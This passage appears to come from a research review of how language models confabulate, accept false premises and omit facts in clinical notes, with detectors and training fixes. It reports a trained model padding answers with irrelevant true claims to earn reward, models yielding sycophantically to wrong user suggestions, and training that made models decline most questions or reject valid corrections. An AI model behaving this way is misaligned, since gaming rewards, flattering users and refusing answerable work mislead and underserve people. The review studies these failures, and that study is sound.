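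Three of the models were also tested on finding added lines, but only in poems and code changes. They scored 86.2% to 99.5%, and their scores for missing lines were 56.9 percentage points lower on average. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because the added lines were about Harry Potter characters and must have been easy to spot in a poem or code.

The proposed explanation is that a model's attention mechanism can focus on text that is present but not on a gap. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, the average score of the same three models rose from 47.5% to 65.8%. This fits the explanation, but the marker also showed the models where to look, which would make the task easier for anyone. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing allergy may be hard to detect.

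These scores are from 2025 models, and a search found no published results for 2026 ones. As of June 2026, models from the original study still held the top four places on the leaderboard of the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. The closest update is in *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could rebuild published benchmarks. It reran *AbsenceBench* with Claude 4 Sonnet, another 2025 model, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes, the model scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on which agent-written version of the test the researchers ran. The poem and number tasks may therefore be close to solved, but the code task remains hard.

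Current models still have trouble recognizing when part of an object is missing from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 pictures and asked nine recent models whether that part was visible. Accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 70.1%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. On the unedited pictures, the models were right at least 94.2% of the time.

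These models had a specific part to look for, so the lack of a target can't explain their errors. The errors may come from expectations about how such objects normally look. Reporting a missing part as visible is also making a false statement, so the result is only indirect evidence about finding omissions in text.

### Eight judges of clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested model judges in a more realistic setting. The judge read a transcript and a note and decided whether the note was sound, without an unedited copy for comparison.

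The study needed notes that were known to lack a particular fact. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the standard, because all 98 that the researchers checked differed materially from their transcripts. The researchers instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, and used audited versions of these lists to repair the notes. In a separate check on other consultations, the same method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down.

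The researchers then made 500 pairs, each consisting of a repaired note and a copy with one error. The copy lacked the main statement of a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT-family model without reasoning. They combined three choices: checking only whether the note was supported or also whether it was complete, requesting a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and asking once or eight times. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5.

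| Judge design | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, missing fact | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
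| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice, because a hospital has only one version of each note. None of the eight designs was usable in that setting. Asking a yes/no question about completeness made the judge flag over 40% of notes with a missing fact, but also nearly a third of the clean notes. The question mostly lowered the judge's threshold for flagging notes, since the AUROC for omissions was between 0.503 and 0.575 in all eight designs, where 0.5 is chance.

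Some of the missing facts still appeared elsewhere in the note, so a judge may have been right not to flag them. But the best design's paired discrimination was only 0.690 even when the fact was completely absent. The omission pairs were also mostly newer than the others, so differences in how the researchers built them could have contributed to the gap between the two kinds of error. But the gap grew slightly when the researchers kept only the omission pairs built in a uniform way.

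Other changes to the judge helped only a little. One judge in commercial use was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered its detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with every wording. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain that carried over to new notes.

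A judge from a different model family, Gemini, did better. With the completeness design that gave a score, it caught 19.1% to 20.5% of notes with omissions while flagging 0.9% to 3.6% of clean ones. The Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from reasoning rather than the model itself. On its better design, it was still much better at detecting added or altered content (paired discrimination of 0.961) than missing facts (0.683).

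Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models that review lists of answers, and Madiraju found one in the largest of four judges of maths solutions. That judge rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. The three smaller judges rejected both at about the same rate, although one of them called nearly everything valid. The judges had to say only whether the answer followed, so accepting a solution that skipped an obvious step was often defensible.

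People may not share model judges' difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, at similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. The task was different and the physicians had no source document, so the comparison with model judges is loose. But if it holds, omissions are not inherently harder to detect, and the imbalance comes from how models process text.

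### Listing the facts first

A judge that can't answer "is anything missing?" may still be able to answer "does this note mention the penicillin allergy?" Fox and colleagues used this idea to build a detector with four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
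3. A judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This detector caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and 39.7% of those missing a critical fact. It also flagged 2.7% of clean notes (3 of 112). It identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for.

The last step matters because one missing fact has little effect on an average. A note that contains 37 of 38 facts has a fact recall of 0.974, but even clean notes averaged only 0.953, and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off on fact recall caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The critical-fact rule used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

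The list of facts accounts for only part of the detector's improvement over the ordinary judge. On the smaller set, adding the list raised the paired discrimination of a judge that still gave one overall score from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the detector that required a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Reasoning also helped, but a judge with both the list and a large reasoning budget reached only 0.699.

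The same procedure can run inside a single model call. The automatic prompt search had produced a prompt instructing the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the judge had no reasoning budget during the search. When given one, the judge caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of clean ones using this prompt. This cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step system. But the judge returned only a score, so a doctor would have to reread the whole note to find the problem.

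The benchmark and the detector both start by listing facts from the transcript, so the detector may do well only because it resembles the way the test was made. The researchers give three reasons to doubt this. The listing method had recovered 99.4% of the facts that people wrote down before the detector existed, without seeing their lists. A much simpler fact-listing method with its own prompts had about the same paired discrimination (0.801) on the same notes. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step detector and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the detector every time. However, that physician was an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

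Listing facts works less well for detecting additions. An invented smoking habit doesn't remove any fact from the list, and the four-step system's average score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, so the system also needs a claim checker. The single call scored 0.978 on this content, so one detector can cover both kinds of error if it makes both comparisons.

Neither method reliably detected when a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. The four-step system flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single call flagged four. In most of these notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor looking for allergies in the allergy section might not see it.

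The error rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a verified omission. The four-step system flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the rest. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, because the earlier review was strict about what counted as an omission. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions, and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. A hospital would need to set its threshold using its own notes.

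### Deciding what should have been there

A list of facts is useful only if it contains the right ones, so Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, learned what to look for from summaries that clinicians had written. They had a model label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include its content. A language model then checks the top 100 against the AI-written summary and flags any that the summary doesn't cover as candidate omissions.

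Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, and did the same for a system that used a language model to judge every sentence's importance.

| Candidates that clinicians confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | Language model ranks every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Average per summary, at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |

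Lin and colleagues report a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth of the other system's. But of the OmitEHR candidates that at least one of the two clinicians confirmed, both confirmed only about half, so what counts as an omission remains partly a matter of judgement. The review also included no deliberately irrelevant candidates, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed one.

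The review measured how many of the system's warnings were justified, but not what share of omissions it found. It may well miss many, because it checks only the top 100 sentences, and these contained only about 52% of the sentences labelled as reflected in the clinician's summary. Some of the others may repeat facts in the top 100. The system also learns from what clinicians usually write, so it could miss the facts they usually leave out.

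*COVERAGE-TRACE* needs no judge. Its score is the change in a summary's log-probability when the researchers alter one fact in the source, averaged over the length of the summary:

Δ = [ln *P*(summary | source) − ln *P*(summary | changed source)] / *T*

Here *T* is the number of words or word fragments in the summary. Suppose a meeting transcript says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools did well, and the researchers change this to "two thirds". A summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" should become much less probable, giving a large Δ. The probability of a summary that says only "a large share" should change less, so a small Δ is a sign of omission.

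The method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four models on 80 pairs of summaries, averaging over up to three replacements for each fact. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. When the researchers paired each summary with changes meant for another one, using one replacement per fact, the AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the signal depends on the right fact.

The method also depends on the wording. When the researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of this from Δ, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, so much of the original signal may come from words the summary shares with the source. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and someone has to choose the fact in advance. Most of the printed examples involve a loss of detail, such as "several years" for "six years", so the results may not apply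 to facts that are left out completely.

### Choosing a detector for each failure

| Detector | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Finds answers that vary, misses repeated errors | Misses premises the model accepts every time | Misses facts absent from every sample |
| Claim-by-claim verification | Yes, if the source is adequate | Only if the request doesn't count as evidence | No |
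| Premise judge | No | Yes, if someone names the false premise | No |
| Whole-note judge | Paired 0.79–0.94 | Not tested separately | Paired 0.50–0.63 |
| Fact list, four steps | Weak (paired 0.66) | Not tested | 24.6% found, 2.7% false alarms |
| Fact list, single call | Paired 0.98 | Not tested | 36.9% found, 6.2% false alarms |
| OmitEHR | No | No | 28–56% of warnings confirmed, share found unknown |
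| COVERAGE-TRACE | No | No | AUROC 0.76–0.83 for a fact chosen in advance |

(The paired figures under confabulation are for added or altered content, which includes some errors that are not confabulations.)

For the telephone note, the best starting point is to verify each claim using only the transcript as evidence. This check should flag the smoking habit, "chest examined" and "chest clear", since the transcript supports none of them, but it would give all three the same label. To find that the mention of an examination came from the doctor, a checker would also have to read the doctor's request and compare its assumptions with the transcript. Without that step, it would count premise acceptance as confabulation.

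Detecting the missing penicillin allergy requires a fact list. The allergy would probably receive a critical grade, so the four-step system would flag the note if it extracted the allergy and correctly judged it absent. If the plan at the end of the note said "avoid penicillin because of allergy", the system would probably not flag the note, even though the allergy section was empty. It could also wrongly flag a note that said "Allergies: see transcript", which does not count as an omission.

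## What do fixes for invented content do to the other two?

The easiest way to make a model state fewer falsehoods is to make it say less. A telephone note cut to one true sentence would have perfect claim precision, but it would omit nearly everything the doctor needed from it.

Training meant to make models more factual can also make them omit more. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five such training methods. FAITH had the highest precision on requests for biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged three words, down from 274. On 500 factual questions, KnowRL raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 2.00% to 5.71%, in line with the published gain. But the model declined 93.0% of the questions after training, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from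 nine to two.

Readers can see these refusals, but a model can leave a doubtful claim out of a longer text without any sign that it did so. The caution that leads a model to refuse quiz questions could therefore lead it to omit information from a consultation note.

### Fewer errors or a better trade-off?

A developer can reduce errors by making a model more cautious, or by making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends plotting a utility-error curve to see which has happened. The curve shows the share of questions a model answers correctly against the share it answers wrongly, as the confidence it needs before answering changes. Making the model more cautious raises that threshold, which moves the model along the curve. If the model gets better at telling right answers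 from wrong ones, the curve itself shifts, and the model gives more right answers for the same number of wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%. For 100 questions, that works out as follows:

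| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Declines when unsure, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 88% |
| Declines when unsure, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 92% |

A developer who reported only that errors had fallen from 25% to 5% could be describing either of the last two rows. A fair comparison looks at how many right answers remain at the same error rate. The loss of right answers becomes negligible (under 5%) only at an AUROC of about 0.95. These figures come from simulated confidence scores, so the loss for a real model could differ.

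Yona and colleagues would prefer models to express doubt instead of withholding answers. A doubtful fact would then stay in the text with a warning, which would avoid both the confident error and the omission. Models are not yet good at this. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means a model's hedging is unrelated to its confidence and 1 means the two match perfectly.

### Training for precision without shorter answers

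In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to make long answers more accurate without making them shorter. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and scored its answers with VeriScore, which splits a text into claims and searches the web for support. The average answer contained 23.5 supported claims and 22.1 unsupported ones, and precision averaged 45.0%.

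They first used supervised training, sampling ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and training the model on the most precise one. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell by more than 25%, to 17.5. Precise answers tend to be shorter, so a model that imitates them also learns to say less.

They then used online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from the reward each one earns. A badly formatted answer earns −1. Any other answer earns:

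reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *J* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages invention, the second discourages short answers and the third discourages irrelevant answers. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

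| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

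(The relevance weight μ is 0.1 wherever the reward includes relevance.)

In the main result, the trained model reached 68.1% precision and made 23% more supported claims than the starting model. That run set λ to 0, so it had no separate reward for detail. Part of the extra detail may come from the reward's first term, because the 1 in its denominator penalises short answers. An answer with one claim, if supported, earns 1/2, while an answer with 20 claims, all supported, earns 20/21.

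The same term also rewards padding. Suppose an answer about a hospital's history has 18 supported claims out of 20, and a padded version adds 20 true but general facts about hospitals. The first term rises from 0.86 to 0.93. If the judge prefers only the shorter answer, its bonus of 0.1 outweighs that gain. With λ at 0.1, however, the detail term gives the padded version another 0.07 (using natural logarithms), so the padded version scores higher overall. This may be why the judge preferred the last model's answers less than half the time. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related problem, that penalising answers with few claims could make a model wordier and less accurate late in training.

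Precision and detail both rose in Chen and colleagues' main run. The run is weaker evidence about omission, because they counted supported claims but did not check whether an answer included the facts that the question required. An answer could therefore gain true claims and still omit a required fact.

They also compared existing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. QwQ 32B made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 compared with 21.9) but was less precise (38.3% compared with 51.4%), which could reflect the trade-off between precision and the number of supported claims. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, so a change in how much it wrote cannot explain the difference.

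### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

Amatya and colleagues repeated this training on the same starting model with much less computing power. They ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

| Measure | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
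| Precision, fact-seeking instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, fact-seeking instructions | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Precision rose by only 1.1 and 2.8 points, and detail fell on both sets. The average reward hardly changed during the run (0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80), so the reinforcement learning had barely begun to have an effect. As Amatya and colleagues say, the run used only a tenth of the training budget, so the result does not show how well the full method works.

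The loss of detail seems to come from the supervised stage. On the benchmark that Amatya and colleagues used for all five methods, that stage alone cut the number of supported claims in biographies from 12.0 to 10.3, and after reinforcement learning it was 10.1. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar drop after their own supervised stage. No one has tested outside the original study whether longer reinforcement learning reliably reverses the drop.

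The training was meant to reduce invention in long answers, but it also made the model guess far more often on short factual questions. The untrained model declined 81.2% of them, answered 3.4% correctly and got 15.4% wrong. The trained model declined only 41.4%, answered 5.2% correctly and got 53.4% wrong. Here too, almost all of the change was present after the supervised stage.

The criticism that the reward favors padding does not depend on the budget. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from an earlier run without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. In the later run, which used the relevance term, 36% of biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Other models that wrote long answers produced such claims about as often, so the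 reproduction shows that the reward favors padding but not that training increased it.

### Rewarding coverage and truth together

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for including particular facts. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, extracted the claims and kept those that Wikipedia supported. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items and used the remaining claims as a checklist. During training, answers received a higher reward for covering the checklist without contradicting it. A second reward came from a small model trained to estimate whether each claim in the answer was true.

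The researchers varied the weights of the two rewards in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on several sets of questions, including LongWiki and LongFact:

| Reward | LongWiki coverage | LongWiki precision | LongFact coverage | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 |
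| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points on LongWiki but nearly halved coverage. On LongFact, the same reward left coverage slightly above the starting model's, so whether coverage falls depends on the questions. With both rewards, coverage and precision rose above the starting level on both sets, which a change in caution alone would not produce.

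The starting model had been trained only on raw text, so it had a lot of room to improve. When Li and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned version, LongWiki coverage still rose from 0.548 to 0.708, but precision rose only from 0.548 to 0.580.

The checklist includes only facts that the starting model stated in at least one of its eight answers, so leaving out any other fact is not penalized. The coverage scores in the table are less specific than the checklist. By the usual definition, they divide the number of supported claims by a fixed limit (32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact), so they measure the amount of supported content in an answer, not whether it includes the required facts. The result is promising for omission, but a direct test would need questions whose required facts are known in advance.

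### Does learning to abstain help with false premises?

A model that has learned to admit ignorance may still fail to question a faulty request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types, including questions with no known answer, questions that lacked necessary information and questions that rested on a false premise. Most models did well when the answer was unknown but struggled with the other types. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

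Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. In the Tülu 3 family, abstention improved on most types of question during supervised and preference training, then declined in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

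Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning helped models reject false claims, which seems to conflict with this result. But they varied how much the same model reasoned, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training. The 24% figure also averages over several types of question, many of which contain no false claim to reject.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models specifically to abstain, some of which penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. All the training questions had answers, but the models didn't know many of them. After training, the five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model abstained on 96% to 100% of questions with unknown answers, but on only 46% to 47% of questions with false premises. Versions of a Qwen model of the same size abstained on 70% to 90% of the false-premise questions.

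Pan and colleagues do not report the untrained models' scores alongside these, so we can't tell how much the training helped. For Llama, though, five quite different methods scored within 1.4 points of each other on false premises, which suggests the choice of method mattered little. Three larger commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3) abstained on 56% to 67% of false-premise questions. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 27 questions. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

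Abstention training works much better when information is missing. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B on a single maths problem that asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. They told a copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained the original, without that instruction, to match the copy's predictions.

| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions it wrongly declined |
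|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, told to abstain when necessary | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one problem | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Before training, the model often detected that information was missing, then invented a value and continued. The training mostly stopped it from inventing a value after detecting the gap. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the training problem, the benefit disappeared.

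All three rows could lie on one curve, in which case the training only moved the model along it. Even so, the trade-off is far better than the one Wagner found for false premises, where telling a Llama model to point out false premises also made it dispute most of the sound ones. The models and questions differ, but it is probably easier to notice that a maths problem lacks a number than that a user's assumption is wrong. Li and Gu tested only missing information, so their success is evidence about a cause of confabulation and not about premise acceptance.

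Other experiments also suggest that abstention training can be narrow. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model to refuse questions where its errors were unconnected to what it had learned about the subject. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its errors drew on real associations with the subject. Abstention can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to admit ignorance. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

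Training a model on false premises can also fail to reduce invented content. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that included false-premise instructions about valid images. The model's failure rate on valid questions about images that could not support an answer then rose from 44.7% to 73.9%, although this was a single training run on one model.

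### Why "I don't know" is the wrong reply to a false premise

If the doctor asks what the chest examination showed and the model replies "I don't know", the doctor can still believe that an examination took place. The reply even suggests that findings exist that the model can't see. A useful reply would say that nobody examined the patient.

AbstentionBench counts both admitting ignorance and pointing out what is wrong with a question as abstention, and its judge gives only a yes or no. A model could therefore score perfectly on the false-premise questions by saying "I don't know" every time. Abstention training might raise the score this way, by replacing an invented finding with "I don't know" without correcting the user's false belief.

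Evaluators can distinguish the two replies. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) prompts the model to answer "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable or lacks information, and "False premise" when it contains a wrong assumption, which the model must also point out. With separate labels, an evaluator could see whether a model trained to abstain had learned to correct the doctor or only to stop inventing the findings.

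## What do fixes for premise acceptance and omission do to the rest?

The doctor in the telephone example wrongly assumed that an examination had taken place. If the note had also given the wrong duration for the cough, the same doctor might have corrected the duration. A model that has learned to distrust users could reject both the false assumption and the correction.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models for this overcorrection. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, and in each one a user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. For two of the models, the table compares how often they accepted a correction with how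 often they stayed truthful when a user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Mistral: truthful despite wrong suggestion | Mistral: valid corrections accepted | Qwen2.5: truthful despite wrong suggestion | Qwen2.5: valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1% | Not reported | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Told to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
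| GRPO, which rewards right final answers | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Without the untrained models' acceptance rates, we can't tell how much of the rejection the fine-tuning caused. The closest available baseline is the step-by-step instruction, which leaves the weights unchanged. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning made the models better at resisting wrong suggestions but worse at accepting right ones, which is what a general increase in distrust would produce. SMART did better on both, so it seems to have improved the models' ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

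SMART searches through possible reasoning steps, exploring more alternatives where the model is uncertain. It rewards each step by how much it reduces the uncertainty (entropy) over possible answers. A step that shifts the probabilities of two answers from 50/50 to 90/10 reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, a gain of about 0.37. A step that increases confidence in a wrong answer could receive the same reward, so the reinforcement learning also rewards a correct final answer.

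The benefits partly carried over between two forms of sycophancy. Training Llama 2 only to withstand pushback raised its truthfulness to 35.2% when the question contained a wrong suggestion, compared with 6.8% for the untrained model in the main test. Such questions are closer to premise acceptance than pushback is, although the user states the falsehood openly instead of presupposing it.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

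A tentative suggestion gives the model little reason to change its mind. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer contrast. If a model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. Giving up the right answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one, and correcting the answer counts as rational updating.

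Before training, the four small open models yielded in 17.1% to 73.6% of cases on average and updated in 53.7% to 64.1%. When the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, they updated in only 40.0% to 55.6%.

The researchers then trained each model in three ways, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Anti-pressure training taught it to keep right answers, updating training taught it to follow evidence, and joint training combined the two sets of examples. These are the changes in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

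| Test | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Updating: yielding | Updating: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
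| AQuA (maths) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

(Less yielding and more updating are improvements. The updating columns use the neutral reference note.)

Across four models and four tests, training models to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations, but it made updating worse in nine of those 12. Training models to update improved updating in 13 combinations, but it increased yielding in seven of those 13. Training for both together produced a trade-off in seven of the 16.

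The joint figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts any decline, however small. Gemma's only trade-off was a 0.5-point fall in updating on EX-FEVER. Other declines were large, such as Llama 3.2 3B's 24.3-point fall in updating on the same test. Qwen3 8B was the hardest model to improve. It rarely yielded before training, and anti-pressure training made it yield more on all four tests.

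Anti-pressure training also changed how often models answered correctly without any follow-up message. Llama 3.1's accuracy in this setting rose by 7.8 points on PopQA and fell by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER, so a fix for sycophancy can make ordinary wrong answers either more or less common.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because yielding and updating share internal mechanisms. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour, 38% to 90% were the same, and the two steering directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84. But they measured both behaviours against a run with no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect how a model reacts to any follow-up. A neutral second message would have been a better baseline.

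### Would matched true and false premises help?

A training set made up only of false premises can't teach a model when to object. If the model challenges every request with probability *c*, its accuracy on that set is *c*, so it does best by always objecting. If each false premise has a true counterpart with the same wording, the accuracy of this blanket policy is:

½*c* + ½(1 − *c*) = ½

The result is the same for any value of *c*, so the model can't improve it by objecting more often. For the consultation note, a developer could pair the request for chest findings with two transcripts, one of a telephone call and one of a clinic visit where the doctor listened to the patient's chest. The model would then have to read the transcript to know whether to object.

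The joint training by Ma and colleagues is the closest available test of matched pairs, but its examples are not truly matched. The pressure and the evidence come in differently worded messages, so a model could learn to resist "I think the answer is" and accept "Here is a reference note" without assessing what either message claims. The questions also differ, since one set contains those the model first got right and the other those it got wrong. The mixed results therefore don't show whether matched pairs would work. Even with such pairs, a model would need enough knowledge to recognise which premise was false.

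Models can correct false premises without often disputing sound ones. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about images, models wrongly corrected about 1% of sound premises, compared with the 57% that Llama disputed when Wagner told it to look for false ones. But the sound premises in *FPCO-Dialog* came at the start of each conversation, so the result doesn't show whether models dispute sound premises more often after several false ones.

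### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training doesn't need a list of correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a user's preference for a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version matched the model's activations, *h*, instead of its words, by minimising the average of ‖*h*(with opinion) − *h*(without opinion)‖² over the layers and the final words shared by the two prompts.

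Both versions made four Gemma models avoid the user's wrong answer more often, by 9.6 to 15.1 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already avoided it 86.0% of the time, improved by 3.2 points with the first version and 0.7 with the second. The five models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by −2.5 to +1.9 points.

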